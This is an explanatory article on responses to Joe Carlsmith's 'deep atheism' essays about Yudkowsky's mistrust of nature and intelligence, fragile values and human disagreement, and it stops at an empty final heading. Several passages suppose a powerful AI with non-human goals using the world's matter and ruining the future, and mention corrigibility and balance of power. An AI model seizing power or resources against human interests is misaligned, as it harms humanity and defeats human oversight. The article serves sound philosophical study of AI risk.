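# Responses to Joe Carlsmith's "deep atheism" essays, and his 2024 interview about them

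## What Carlsmith meant by deep atheism

Deep atheism is the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's term for a fundamental mistrust of nature and of intelligence by itself. He introduced it in January 2024 to describe an attitude he found in the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose essays and fiction did much to start debate about the danger of advanced AI. Carlsmith also takes that danger seriously. He worked at the time for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and had already written a long report on whether power-seeking AI threatens humanity's survival. He wanted to examine the philosophy underlying Yudkowsky's version of the worry and where it leads if followed to its conclusion.

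The term comes from a series of ten essays that Carlsmith published on his website, on the effective altruist EA Forum, and on LessWrong, the home of the "rationalist" community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing. *Otherness and control in the age of AGI* (Carlsmith, 2024) introduced the series on 2 January as a study of how agents with different values should relate to one another, and of the ethics of seeking and sharing power. The series ended on 18 June with *Loving a world you don't trust* (2024). Throughout, Carlsmith uses the Chinese words "yin" to mean receiving and letting go and "yang" to mean acting and controlling. Much of his concern is that some ways of talking about AI risk push people toward ever more yang. He says his target is an abstracted outlook that Yudkowsky's writings often express, more than Yudkowsky's own views.

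### From an indifferent universe to a dangerous AI

Carlsmith derives deep atheism in the second essay, *Deep atheism and AI risk*. He opens with Werner Herzog's film *Grizzly Man*, about Timothy Treadwell, who lived among bears until one ate him. Herzog criticizes Treadwell for never taking seriously the "overwhelming indifference" of nature. Carlsmith sees the same view of nature in Yudkowsky.

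Carlsmith starts from what he calls shallow atheism, which claims only that no all-good creator made the world. The familiar evidence includes parasitic wasp larvae that eat caterpillars alive from the inside, and old elephants that starve when their last set of teeth falls out. Human free will can't be blamed for either. A shallow atheist can still place a believer's kind of trust in parents or teachers, in science, or in a tradition or community. The deep atheist looks for these substitute gods and withdraws that trust from them as well.

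Part of the reason for withdrawing trust is scout mindset, the rationalists' name for the motivation to see things as they are, not as one wishes they were. A scout may not rule out a possibility because it would be too horrible, or raise the odds of another because it would be comforting, so reality could turn out to be as bad as the evidence allows. Carlsmith thinks any honest way of forming beliefs involves this much, but he also thinks it isn't enough to support Yudkowsky's view, because the lack of a guarantee doesn't by itself mean that we are unsafe. Scouts can still trust their parents or institutions if these have a good record. Checking everything for oneself takes effort, and it is worthwhile only if one's own answer is likely to be better than the one being checked.

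In Carlsmith's account, deep atheism rests partly on observing death, disease, poverty, and animals being eaten alive. He finds Yudkowsky most powerful on this subject. It also rests on an argument about what to expect of a thing before examining it, which is the most original part of the essay.

If a perfect God were the source of everything, then whatever exists would ultimately be good, even where nobody could see how. Without God, being real and being good are orthogonal, meaning that a real thing might be good, but its being real is no reason to expect that. Carlsmith compares a detective who has a million possible murderers and starts by asking whether Mortimer Snodgrass did it. The detective needs a great deal of evidence to single Snodgrass out. Being good, for most people's idea of good, is likewise a particular way for a thing to be, so expecting it also takes evidence. A shaken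 box of sand almost never forms a sandcastle. It almost never forms anything terrible either, since being terrible is also a particular way to be. An unexamined thing is probably blank, and indifferent to what anyone cares about.

Whether the starting guess is pessimistic depends on what one counts as good. Carlsmith notes that if the absence of suffering matters most, the starting guess is optimistic, because most arrangements of sand don't suffer. Suffering-focused ethics, usually considered gloomy, is then the optimistic view, at least before anyone looks at the evidence. Yudkowsky counts far fewer arrangements as good. Carlsmith concedes that the argument is far from rigorous, that he has no exact account of what makes one way of being more "particular" than another, and that evidence can very quickly outweigh a starting guess. Most arrangements of atoms are not cars, for example, but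 cars exist. The argument about starting guesses therefore cannot establish the conclusion alone. It explains why Yudkowsky puts the burden of proof on the optimist, but the conclusion still depends mostly on the evidence.

Deep atheism, as Carlsmith describes it, involves distrust of intelligence as well as nature. Yudkowsky has enormous respect for what intelligence can do, but he respects it as a means of steering toward goals, and Carlsmith adds that it cannot choose the goals. Intelligence can supply facts, expose the structure of an argument, help people understand their own psychology and invent new cases to test their concepts, but it cannot add a new value on its own. When reasoning leads someone to give up one goal, it does so for the sake of another goal the person already had. This is David Hume's claim that reason serves the passions. It applies orthogonality to intelligence,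 so that being intelligent, like being real, does not by itself make a thing good.

Moral realists, who hold that moral truths exist independently of what anyone values, can reply that a sufficiently intelligent AI might discover those truths and act on them. Carlsmith asks how it would discover them. If moral truth never affects the natural world, then nobody has grounds for thinking that evolution gave humans the right intuitions, and humans are no better placed to know moral truth than an AI that wants only paperclips. If minds can learn moral truth through reason, realists should predict that aliens and AIs will come to agree with humans about ethics much as they would about mathematics. That would be very good news, but Yudkowsky thinks it unlikely. Many realists retreat to a middle position, that a smart AI would know what is right but might not care. Carlsmith finds this hard to distinguish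 in practice from Yudkowsky's view, since everyone already agrees that such an AI would know what humans mean by "good."

On Carlsmith's reading, Yudkowsky still trusts the human heart. Nature was indifferent, but it produced humans, who care about love, friendship and pleasure, and whose values are somewhat similar to one another's. For an anti-realist, who denies that moral truths hold independently of anyone's values, it is no lucky coincidence that humans value what they call good. A powerful AI without human values would be dangerous because it would have the intelligence to remake the world but no preference for what people value. Even without hating anyone, it would use the world's matter for something else, and the future would be a wreck by human standards.

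Carlsmith rejects little of this. In the third essay, he writes that he too is a shallow atheist, doubts moral realism and aspires to be a scout. He is uneasy about what happens when someone takes this reasoning further.

### Turning the argument on other people

It keeps going in the fifth essay, dated 11 January. The essay before it took up a complaint by the economist Robin Hanson, that people worried about AI treat the AIs as alien "others" and want too much control over the values that shape the future. Carlsmith (2024), in *An even deeper atheism*, argues that the complaint gets stronger once other parts of Yudkowsky's thinking come into view. The argument uses the word "paperclipper," after the imaginary AI that turns the universe into paperclips, for any agent whose goals, fully pursued, would leave a future worthless by one's own values. Laid out in order, it runs:

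1. Value is fragile: a future optimized for slightly wrong values would lose almost everything of worth.
2. Optimization will be extreme. Unless civilization collapses or people actively coordinate against it, something will become vastly powerful and push the whole reachable universe toward whatever it favors.
3. Human values differ from one another, and nothing guarantees that reflection would make them the same.
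4. So almost any other human, in that position, would produce a future worthless by one's own values. Other humans are paperclippers.
5. A person's values also shift over time. So one's later self is a paperclipper too.

The fragility premise is Yudkowsky's. Remove boredom from an otherwise correct list of human values, he suggests, and the future might consist of one superb experience replayed forever. The nearest thing to a formal argument that Carlsmith has seen for it is extremal Goodhart, the tendency of two measures that agree in ordinary cases to come apart when one of them is pushed to its extreme. Call the true measure of value U and the slightly wrong one V. Among the outcomes people normally choose between, U and V rise and fall together. A very powerful optimizer searches a far larger space for the point where V is highest, and out there the correlation has broken down. Learning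 that V is at its maximum then says nothing about U, so the best estimate of U is its average over the whole space:

E[U | V is maximal] ≈ E[U]

Someone who finds a random arrangement of matter worthless should expect to find this outcome worthless too. Carlsmith does not call the argument conclusive. Without an account of when and why the correlation fails, it does not show that every small error is fatal.

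Carlsmith focuses mostly on how people differ in what they value. Some of his friends would happily accept endless repetition of the best experience, or a life of bliss inside a simulation, both of which Yudkowsky gives as examples of a ruined future. Carlsmith also quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who observes that moral systems agree on everyday matters, such as giving to charity and not robbing the poor, because people built them to fit the same intuitions about everyday life. Alexander says these systems disagree when taken to extremes, where utilitarianism leads to a universe of rats on heroin and religious morality leads to people singing hymns inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

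Humans share bodies, genes and much of their upbringing, so they might converge on the same values if they thought long enough. Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended, and says a deep atheist especially should be wary of convenient hypotheses. He also asks which part of the case against AI fails to apply to people. Yudkowsky argues that reality corrects false beliefs but not bad goals, so an AI reflecting on its goals could end up almost anywhere. Nate Soares, also of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects early AI minds to be piles of kludges whose final aims depend on how they happen to resolve their inner conflicts. Similarly, two utilitarians who begin with nearly the same idea of pleasure could settle on slightly different versions of it, and by the fragility premise each would then regard the other's perfect universe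 as close to worthless.

The last step is half a joke: if reading a book, falling in love or having indigestion changes someone's values even slightly, only their earlier self could have been trusted with the future. Carlsmith says this isn't Yudkowsky's view, and he doesn't hold it himself. He expects that a great many humans would do far better with the future than an AI that maximizes paperclips (a "paperclipper"). But he argues that the premises lead toward this conclusion, so anyone who wants to stop short of it must drop or complicate one of them, or add some fact about humans that softens the result. A LessWrong reviewer who returned to the essay two years later still valued its explicit inference that if extreme optimization for anything but one's own exact values is terrible, other humans with power should be frightening in roughly the way a paperclipper is.

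Carlsmith instead takes the absurd ending to show that the standard itself is the problem. Hardly anyone would pass a test of how good the universe would be if they became superintelligent, turned their motives into a consistent formula and then rearranged the galaxies to suit it. Human societies have never depended on people passing it. People with different values live together partly because they share norms, and partly because laws, incentives and checks on power keep any one of them from taking control of everything. So he proposes thinking of AI alignment less as a "values problem" and more as a "balance of power problem."

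Carlsmith warns that AI may upset the existing balances of power. A world of many AIs with different goals is not obviously better for humans than a world with one, if the goals are things like making staples or thumbtacks and humans die either way. He thinks people should expect bad treatment when agents indifferent to their welfare hold nearly all the power. He therefore thinks goodness needs enough hard power to protect itself, but he denies that it needs to rule everything or to treat agents with other values as a paperclipper would.

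### How the forums received the essays

A LessWrong moderator curated *Deep atheism and AI risk*, which recommends it to all the site's readers, but remarked that it was more long-winded and meandering than it might have been. GreaterWrong, an alternative interface to LessWrong and the EA Forum, lists the essay with 70 points and four comments on the EA Forum. It lists *An even deeper atheism* with 26 points there, and with 125 points and 47 comments on LessWrong. These scores are respectable, but other essays in the series did much better. GreaterWrong shows 337 points for *On green*, about respect for nature and tradition, and 322 for *Gentleness and the artificial Other*, which opened the series. Unlike the two atheism essays, both rank among the fifty highest-scoring LessWrong posts of 2024.

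The essays were better received in hindsight. The LessWrong Review is the site's yearly vote, with written reviews, on which older posts have lasting value. The 2024 review began with 4,826 posts, of which members nominated 671, and 363 people voted. *Voting results for the 2024 review* reports that Carlsmith wrote six of the top fifty posts, including the winner. The six include both atheism essays, and LessWrong puts *On green* at the top of its page for that year, which suggests that it won. The voters were a few hundred regulars of the site most shaped by Yudkowsky, so the result is good evidence that people close to his outlook found the essays worth keeping, but much weaker evidence that they agreed with the essays.

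The phrase "deep atheism" may have been remembered better than the argument behind it. One reviewer on LessWrong praised the essay for giving a short name to something hard to pin down, but admitted on rereading it to having forgotten almost all the details. By then, the writer and physicist Michael Nielsen had used the phrase on his website, in *Notes on deep atheism* (2025), to ask how personal tragedy or an encounter with nature's brutality can change a person's stance toward the universe. Nielsen's version is a little darker because he describes a reality "fundamentally hostile or indifferent" to human flourishing, while Carlsmith's argument requires only indifference.

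## Whether the essays describe Yudkowsky fairly

Carlsmith's portrait of Yudkowsky is hard to check because it mixes three kinds of statement. Some are about what Yudkowsky believes, which quotations can settle. Others are about where those beliefs lead if one follows them further than Yudkowsky does, which is a matter of argument. The rest describe a mood that readers can pick up from Yudkowsky's writing without accepting any premise, and the best evidence for that is whether other readers feel it too. A search found no reply from Yudkowsky.

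### Belief, momentum and mood

Most of the statements about belief appear in *Deep atheism and AI risk*, and Carlsmith supports many of them with quotations from Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky tells his readers, "You are not safe. Ever." The withdrawal of trust from parents and teachers also comes from Yudkowsky's own writing. His parents were Orthodox Jews, and he says that rejecting their religion "broke my core emotional trust in the sanity of the people around me." He adds that people don't start growing as rationalists until this happens to them.

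In the fifth essay, Carlsmith is mostly arguing about where Yudkowsky's beliefs lead. When he reaches the prospect of a person trusting only their present self, he writes that "this isn't Yudkowsky's view," but that Yudkowsky's commitments have "a certain momentum in this direction." He applies a similar caveat to the whole series in its introduction, where he says he is not ultimately concerned with "Yudkowsky's views per se." He also asks readers not to confuse their opinion of Yudkowsky with their opinion of AI risk, since fundamentalist Christians, deep ecologists and solipsists can all want AI not to kill everyone.

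The caveat answers the charge that Carlsmith attributes to Yudkowsky things he didn't say, but Carlsmith still has to get the premises right. The conclusion that other people are paperclippers follows only if value is fragile in almost every direction, so that any small difference ruins the future. Yudkowsky's best-known statement of the idea is weaker. He says that losing certain single things, such as boredom, would empty the future of value, but adds that "not every single blow will shatter all value." Elsewhere he seems to go further, saying that if someone had an exact 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness and began to mutate it, the value of the result would fall off rapidly. Carlsmith quotes both passages and says only that Yudkowsky "at times" seems to make the general claim, which is fair.

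Yudkowsky also requires an AI to want exactly what humans would want on reflection only if it will run the galaxies with nobody able to stop it. He contrasts this with a "corrigible" AI, which lets people correct it even though its goals aren't quite theirs. Carlsmith mentions this alternative, then points out that humans aren't corrigible either. By adding that point himself, Carlsmith applies to other people a standard Yudkowsky set for an all-powerful machine.

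Some readers had trouble telling Carlsmith's own views from those he was describing. One LessWrong commenter objected that nobody should trust even their present self with unlimited power, so the deeper atheism was "just wrong or not a viable option," and then admitted being unsure what Carlsmith himself concluded. In a different exchange, another commenter pointed out that Carlsmith was exploring the position, not endorsing it.

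Carlsmith is least guarded when he describes mood. He says that the constant vigilance of Yudkowsky's fictional characters sometimes strikes him as "grinding and relentless and tiring." He also says that one way to have nothing above you is to put everything else below, and that being "above" is "an extremely core Yudkowskian vibe." Readers may recognize what he means, but he introduces this judgment of Yudkowsky with "let's face it" and doesn't support it with a quotation.

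Carlsmith's account of the wider mood has better support, because people who admire Yudkowsky's writing recognized it. The moderator who curated the essay had thought about atheism for years before reading Yudkowsky's *Beyond the Reach of God*, and already believed that there was no God and that bad things happen. Yudkowsky's piece still came as a shock, and the moderator could not explain why until reading Carlsmith's essay. Another reader said the essay explained an idea implicit in many parts of the "sequences," Yudkowsky's long run of blog posts, that they had never managed to identify.

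Carlsmith also defends Yudkowsky against criticism he thinks is mistaken. In *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, he rejects Robin Hanson's suggestion that people like Yudkowsky are prejudiced in favor of biological minds. He says they are generally happy to care about the welfare of AIs, at least where that means something like happy sentience, and don't mind at all that an AI's mind is made of silicon. He also denies that shaping the values of future people amounts to brainwashing them. Suppose a boulder is rolling toward a button that will create Sally, a paperclipper, and someone diverts it toward a button that will create Bill, who believes in following moral rules. That person hasn't brainwashed Sally, because she never existed. Carlsmith is still uneasy about controlling future values, but he doesn't exaggerate Yudkowsky's views to justify his unease.

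### Yudkowsky's view of morality

Carlsmith says that moral anti-realism is central to Yudkowsky's expectation that an AI's values will go wrong, though he notes that people seldom call it by that name. LessWrong commenters disagreed about how to classify Yudkowsky's view. One described him as a moral fictionalist, meaning someone who treats moral talk as a useful story. The commenter compared this to biologists saying that an organ evolved in order to do something, which is strictly false because evolution has no purposes, but is easier to think with than the literal truth. The same commenter complained that Yudkowsky had never tried to justify his view. A second commenter called that complaint "pretty ridiculous," given the long series of posts Yudkowsky wrote on the subject, and thought he was a plain anti-realist. A third suggested quasi-realism, because Yudkowsky doesn't count moral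 facts among the basic contents of the universe but thinks people can't step outside human values, which will therefore always seem real and compelling to them.

Yudkowsky's own posts explain why the labels vary. He imagines a species called the Pebblesorters, who devote themselves to piling pebbles into correct heaps. A heap is correct if it has a prime number of pebbles. If every Pebblesorter came to approve of a heap of nine, they would all be mistaken, because their approval can't make nine prime. Likewise, Yudkowsky says, human decisions don't make a thing right, and what is right doesn't "vary from planet to planet." But he doesn't think humans and Pebblesorters disagree with each other, because the Pebblesorters are concerned with what is prime and humans with what is right.

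The commenter who had called Yudkowsky an anti-realist compared this to mathematical proof. Whether a theorem follows from a given set of axioms is an objective question. On this reading, accidents of human evolution supplied the axioms of morality, and Yudkowsky makes those axioms part of the meaning of "right." After rereading the Pebblesorter passage, the commenter decided, without much confidence, that Yudkowsky was closer to a realist. He would have been an anti-realist if he had invented a new word for what humans would approve after ideal reflection, instead of using "right," and almost nothing else in the posts would have needed to change.

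Part of the dispute is about a word, but it affects how well Carlsmith describes Yudkowsky. Carlsmith (2024) told a class at Stanford in October that the outlook rests on "subjectivism about value," in which what is valuable relative to an agent depends on that agent's psychology. This is a poor description of the Pebblesorter posts. Yudkowsky says that a paperclip maximizer isn't concerned with what is right at all, not that making paperclips is right relative to the maximizer.

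In the same lecture, however, Carlsmith says that the anti-realism he cares about most is the claim that intelligent agents don't come to share the same values as they get smarter, and that some kinds of moral realism are compatible with it. Yudkowsky certainly believes this claim. Carlsmith gives the example of a chess program, which will keep playing chess however good it becomes and never decide to help the meek instead. He pictures a mind's values as a classifier that sorts situations into types and is connected to whatever moves the mind to act. A designer could connect it to any feature of the world, so there is no reason to expect the connection to change as the mind gets smarter. A Pebblesorter genius would likewise be better at finding primes. Carlsmith therefore describes Yudkowsky correctly on the point that matters for AI, even if Yudkowsky sounds much more like a believer in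 right and wrong than the word "anti-realist" suggests.

### Whether Yudkowsky thinks humans would agree

Yudkowsky's trust in human hearts would be easiest to defend if humans ended up with the same values after enough reflection. In the lecture, Carlsmith calls this a "somewhat implicit assumption" behind some discussions of AI risk, but he does not say that Yudkowsky asserts it. One LessWrong commenter guessed that Yudkowsky believes it and is wrong, and another asked whether Yudkowsky had ever said so.

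The first commenter answered with a passage from the metaethics posts. Yudkowsky writes there that a paperclip maximizer and a pencil maximizer aren't disagreeing about anything, because they are different processes pushing toward different results. He recommends against taking this view of other people. He says even a psychopath shares a moral frame of reference with everyone else if they would, when fully informed, choose to take a pill that cured the condition. He allows that some psychopaths might refuse the pill. But he thinks "we have nothing to argue about" is so extreme that people should save it for paperclip maximizers and not use it on humans whose arguments they dislike.

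The commenter admitted that the passage wasn't conclusive, and relied on a strong impression from recently reading the whole series. The commenter thought many of the posts make sense only if differences between human brains don't affect what people would value after ideal reflection, except possibly in psychopaths. The quoted passage supports a weaker claim, because two people can have plenty to argue about, and can change each other's minds on many questions, and still disagree at the end.

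Another commenter remembered the posts in roughly that way. On this reading, human moralities share some basic pieces and methods of combining them, so reflection should lead people to a fairly small region of all the goals a mind could have. This seems the best reading of Yudkowsky, but Carlsmith's argument still applies, because a region can be tiny compared with the space of all possible goals and still contain people who would ruin the future by one another's standards. The same commenter didn't expect a psychopath to end up wanting paperclips, but also didn't expect to be happy, or perhaps even to exist, in the psychopath's ideal world.

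The commenter who had asked for evidence was thinking of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI act on what humanity would want after ideal reflection, so far as those wants agree. As this commenter recalled the proposal, the system would check whether human values cohere and shut itself down if they didn't. Nobody would include such a check if they were certain of agreement. The check suggests that Yudkowsky considered agreement likely enough to make the system worth building, but it doesn't show how likely he thought it was. It is also evidence against another commenter's jibe that AI safety people assume humanity's CEV exists because they would like it to.

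Another commenter was surprised that Yudkowsky apparently thinks even the ancient Athenians might not share our values on reflection. Carlsmith sounds more hopeful about them. Hanson argues that values have changed over history mostly through competition and chance, and little through reason. Carlsmith replies that Hanson may overestimate how horrified the ancient Greeks would be by the modern world on reflection. On a traditional view, which Carlsmith sets out without fully endorsing, someone could sit down with Aristotle and help him see that slavery is wrong. If the report about the Athenians is accurate, Yudkowsky is not confident that humans would agree on values, and the commenter who described him as confident overstated the case.

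A different commenter accused Yudkowsky of "strategically lying" about how far human values conflict, to keep people working together against extinction. Another reader objected that this was a serious charge, that the commenter hadn't distinguished lying from sincerely holding a different belief, and that Carlsmith had said nothing about lying. To illustrate what most people would want on reflection, the accuser had cited a tabloid story about a lottery winner who spent millions on drugs and orgies. The reader pointed out that lottery winners in tabloids aren't a fair sample of humanity, and someone else added that the man had also given £1 million each to his mother, aunt and sister.

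The accuser then claimed to have other evidence that was too sensitive to share, saying that several prominent people had privately said they expected serious conflicts between human values but thought it unwise to say so publicly. Even if true, this report about unnamed people is not evidence that Yudkowsky lied. There is also a simpler explanation for why he says so little about these conflicts. According to Carlsmith, when people ask whose values an AI should have, Yudkowsky and his allies usually reply that they are fighting over a "poisoned banana," because an AI that nobody can align will kill them all. They give this reason openly, and people can hold it while believing that humans would disagree a great deal.

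### The cannibal beetles

Carlsmith's picture of Yudkowsky's view of nature includes an experiment on beetles, and there he caught what looks like a mistake. Yudkowsky describes the experiment in *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences. Some biologists before 1966 believed that predators would hold back from breeding so as not to exhaust their prey. Yudkowsky explains why evolution would seldom produce this. If some foxes have fewer cubs, the rabbits they spare will feed the cubs of foxes that didn't hold back. Restraint can spread only if

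C/B < F_ST

where C is what restraint costs the animal, B is the benefit to its neighbors, and F_ST measures how closely related neighbors are on average. Yudkowsky cites a simulation with groups of 25 animals in which restraint cost 3 percent of an animal's fitness, and fully restrained groups were twice as fit as selfish ones. Restrained and selfish animals both survived. When the groups had 50 members, or the cost rose to 6 percent, only the selfish ones did.

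The biologist Michael Wade created strong selection between groups, which is rare in nature, by repeatedly choosing laboratory groups of flour beetles based on how many beetles they contained. After nine rounds, according to *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor*, the groups selected to be large averaged 178 beetles and those selected to be small averaged 20. Yudkowsky says that in the small groups the adults "adapted to cannibalize eggs and larvae, especially female larvae." He calls this "massively obvious in retrospect," and blames the earlier biologists for expecting nature to share their sense of beauty.

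Carlsmith repeats the claim but adds in parentheses that he can't find the result in the paper Yudkowsky cites, Wade's 1976 study. He explains in a footnote that, in Wade's table, adults from the small groups ate eggs and larvae at lower rates than adults from groups Wade hadn't selected for size, and at about the same rates as adults from the large groups. Carlsmith found nothing about female larvae, but he allows that Yudkowsky might have had another paper in mind.

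A LessWrong commenter checked Wade's paper and partly defended Yudkowsky. The table's averages for each kind of group hide large differences between the separate small populations. Five of the nine traits Wade measured varied significantly between these populations. Some had more cannibalism than the unselected beetles, while others developed more slowly or were less fertile. As Wade put it, "there are many ways to achieve low population size." The commenter couldn't find anything about female larvae either, and thought that if adults had singled them out, the sex ratio should have varied between populations. Apparently it did not.

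The commenter also probably misread Wade in taking him to mean that the small groups were more cannibalistic on average. Wade says that these groups equaled or exceeded the unselected groups on the traits he measured, and he calls their low numbers unexpected. More cannibalism would easily explain the low numbers, so he presumably meant that the groups did as well or better on traits that help a population grow. This reading also fits the averages Carlsmith saw in the table.

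Cannibalism did evolve in some of the beetles, and Yudkowsky was right that selection can produce something much uglier than its admirers expect. But he was wrong to present cannibalism as the only result. He wrote that selecting for small groups would "of course" not favor animals that restrained their own breeding, yet some of Wade's populations had fewer offspring, which is close to what he ruled out. The wasp larvae and starving elephants are enough to support his case for nature's indifference without the beetles. But he had accused biologists of choosing answers to suit their taste, and here he seems to have accepted a grim answer too easily. Carlsmith deserves credit for checking a story that already suited his portrait.

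### The message some readers took from the series

One reviewer liked the essays very much but thought they encouraged a mistaken view of Yudkowsky. Writing about two years after the series, beneath Carlsmith's introduction to it, the reviewer reported having voted in the LessWrong Review for every essay in the series and having read many of them several times. The reviewer tended to agree with Carlsmith's direct arguments but disagreed with an "anti-Yudkowsky" message that the series hints at and that other people had read into it. According to that message, humanity should deal with the danger of superintelligent AI through something like niceness and respect for boundaries. The reviewer thought this would be nice but that "no such viable plan exists."

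Carlsmith warns readers against part of this message. In the Stanford lecture, he says it would be a mistake to reject deep atheism, or to decide that the danger from AI isn't real, just because either belief could be used to justify frightening behavior. He adds that AI risk is mostly a technical problem, and that the philosophy easily distracts people because it is more fun. But the essays do contain the hint that the reviewer saw. Carlsmith presents niceness, tolerance and respect for boundaries as part of his answer to the urge for control, and says these norms also help agents with different values cooperate, for reasons that "might continue to apply in the AI case." A reader who wants a plan can easily find the beginnings of one there. Carlsmith doesn't say how such a plan would restrain an AI that had no need to cooperate, and until someone does, Yudkowsky can accept most of what the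 essays say about ethics without becoming any less worried.

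## Whether mistrust of nature and of other people is justified

Many readers set Yudkowsky aside and argued about the ideas themselves. Some of their objections apply only to the language of mistrust, while others dispute a premise the argument needs.

### Treating nature as an enemy

One LessWrong commenter thought deep atheism wasn't atheistic enough. The commenter argued that trust and distrust are social emotions, so feeling either toward nature means treating it as a person. Believers see this person as a friend, and the commenter thought deep atheists had only turned the friend into an enemy. A more thorough atheist would stop seeing nature as a person, then do the same with governments, corporations and AI, and finally with the processes that make up their own mind.

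This objection applies to the word "mistrust" and its mood, but not to the argument about starting guesses, whose conclusion is that we should expect an unexamined thing to be indifferent. People also trust ice to hold their weight without supposing that the ice likes them. Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky, who wrote after his own brother died at nineteen that he would call the universe evil if a mind had arranged such things, but that, having weighed the evidence, he doesn't believe it is evil. Yet in the same passage Yudkowsky describes an anger that "burns to tear apart the way-things-are," and Carlsmith calls nature a terrible mother who eats her babies for breakfast. Such language makes it easy to forget that the argument gives reason to expect only indifference.

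Another commenter rejected shallow atheism, the argument's starting point, and said that suffering has no bearing on whether God exists, because a powerful enough creator can do whatever he wants. Someone replied that suffering is an old argument against a god who deserves worship, and that a god who doesn't care about people is just another hungry bear. The argument works as well with a cruel or careless god as with no god, since neither guarantees that real things are good. Nielsen reports a related objection to the term "deep atheism," which is that a deep atheist can believe fervently in a cruel God, or in a loving God and a hostile universe. His best alternative is "cosmic pessimist," which he thinks has problems too.

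In an appendix to *On green*, Carlsmith admits that deep atheists have their own trouble with the gap between being real and being good. They think nature is all there is, so their values must be part of nature too. Evolution produced those values, but it also produced parasitic wasps, so having evolved is no reason to call a value good. A deep atheist who wants any ethics has to take guidance from some part of nature, and usually chooses their own heart. Carlsmith concludes that everyone trusts some part of reality, and that people who revere nature often trust more of it. He has less sympathy for anyone who tries to learn what is right from what nature as a whole "wants." His concession makes it harder to dismiss reverence for nature as simple confusion, but it doesn't change what people should expect from something they haven't examined.

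The main part of *On green* describes a contrasting attitude of respect for nature and for what already exists, called "green" after a color in the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. In a later review, John Wentworth called deep atheism "straightforwardly correct" and guessed that green is a feeling of love produced by the hormone oxytocin, which he suspects he is genetically unable to feel. Someone replied that people who respect what they don't understand are less likely to cause disasters and easier for others to trust. Another reader agreed with deep atheism but said its believers easily come to see a neutral world as their enemy, and so interfere where things would have organized themselves well. A reviewer who reread the whole series found the writing exquisite but the payoff small, and thought Carlsmith ended up close to Yudkowsky. Carlsmith had already told his Stanford class that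 the series wasn't "especially focused".

### A universe that permits safety

Nielsen accepts that the universe looks indifferent but objects to the gloom. He calls himself an "optimistic cosmist," someone who notices how much safety an indifferent universe allows. Nothing obvious in the laws of physics suggests friendliness, he argues, yet people live in a fairly friendly corner of the universe, much of which they built themselves. They could build it only because the universe has several properties that nobody would have predicted. Stable things that repair and copy themselves can arise and evolve, and some of them, though tiny, can discover mathematics, form simple theories that work, and use those theories to change their surroundings. One can easily imagine a universe that nothing inside it could understand or control.

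As evidence, Nielsen points to several billion people who will eat more than 2,000 calories a day for most of their lives, learn to read, and live past seventy. He also mentions immune systems, courts and military defense, which protect people who seldom have to think about them. He concedes that there is a selection effect, because people can only ask this question in a universe where people can exist. But that effect doesn't explain why billions of them live past seventy, since people who died at thirty could have asked it too.

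Nielsen's objection therefore challenges the evidence for pessimism, but not the claim that being real is no reason to expect a thing to be good. Yudkowsky could accept most of the objection, because he also thinks that intelligence can remake the world, but he fears that a different intelligence will do it. Nielsen takes this fear seriously, and discusses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's Vulnerable World Hypothesis, roughly the idea that many civilizations will eventually invent something that destroys them. If it is true, the properties that let people build safe places also ensure that people will destroy those places. Nielsen counts belief in the hypothesis as a form of deep atheism. He says that the prospect of superintelligent AI is testing his own habitual optimism.

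He also asks whether deep atheism could be a scientific question and thinks it would need a great deal of work first. "Friendly" and "hostile" seem like natural categories to humans, who come from a branch of life in which friendliness evolved. Sharks have little of it, and amoebas have less. The wasp that eats a caterpillar alive horrifies people, and Nielsen wonders whether it is bad in any other sense. He suspects that someone could make these ideas less human-centered, perhaps by asking whether evolution tends to produce friendliness elsewhere.

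A reviewer who returned to *Deep atheism and AI risk* two years later was more doubtful, and thought that the truth of deep atheism is probably at or beyond the limits of what people can settle by argument. Nobody can write down all their values, or all the assumptions about reality that they bring to new evidence, or hand their brain to someone else to inspect. A good philosopher can argue persuasively for either side, but the reviewer doubted that anyone's outlook rests on such arguments. The reviewer found the term useful but advised ordinary people against trying to adopt deep atheism as a creed, expecting it to do them no good.

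The reviewer is probably right about the outlook as a whole but too pessimistic about its parts. People can check whether a particular hospital or government has earned their trust, and they can test whether AIs with different training come to share the same goals. Carlsmith's argument depends mostly on evidence of this kind, which people can collect even if they disagree about the character of the universe.

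### Whether intelligence leads to goodness

The same reviewer disliked the section on moral realism most, and thought a stronger version would give moral claims a status like that of mathematical ones. Real numbers don't exist in an inaccessible place outside nature, and whether aliens would use them depends on which ideas different minds invent. The reviewer would be surprised if any advanced mind in this universe had no equivalent of the counting numbers. Aliens might not use human mathematicians' particular axioms for set theory, but they would very likely develop something like a number line. Reasoning might likewise lead different minds to some of the same moral conclusions.

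This objection only weakly challenges the premise that intelligence by itself doesn't make a thing good. The reviewer makes only a weak form of the prediction that Carlsmith had expected from such realists, and says it doesn't solve the problem of AI risk. Numbers are also an unusually favorable example, because any mind that builds things has a reason to learn arithmetic, whatever it wants to build. Moral conclusions would spread for the same reason only if acting on them served almost any goal, including the goals of a mind much stronger than everyone around it.

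Another commenter tried to draw a reason of this kind from the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, for whom being an agent means following the rules of a game of giving and asking for reasons. The commenter argued that only a group that plays this game can do science, and only a group that can do science will be powerful, so humans will meet either fellow players or creatures too weak to worry about. But a paperclipper can give good reasons for its beliefs about metal, and the rules of the game don't require it to care whether anyone is suffering.

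Michele Campolo, who replied to Carlsmith on the EA Forum on 8 January 2024, thought the answer depends heavily on how people design the AI. People could build an AI with many human biases and design it to work out for itself what to believe and what is right. Campolo suspected that some effective altruists, and rationalists in particular, underestimate how easily this approach might produce an AI that dislikes suffering.

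The proposal is compatible with the claim that intelligence alone can't supply values, because the human biases supply them. Campolo disagrees with Yudkowsky on the engineering question of how hard it is to give a machine a good start. Even if Campolo is right about suffering, disliking it is only one value. Carlsmith points out that negative utilitarians, who aim only to reduce suffering, would aim for nothingness if they could remake the universe. An AI that disliked suffering and cared about little else might do the same.

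### More people and more AIs

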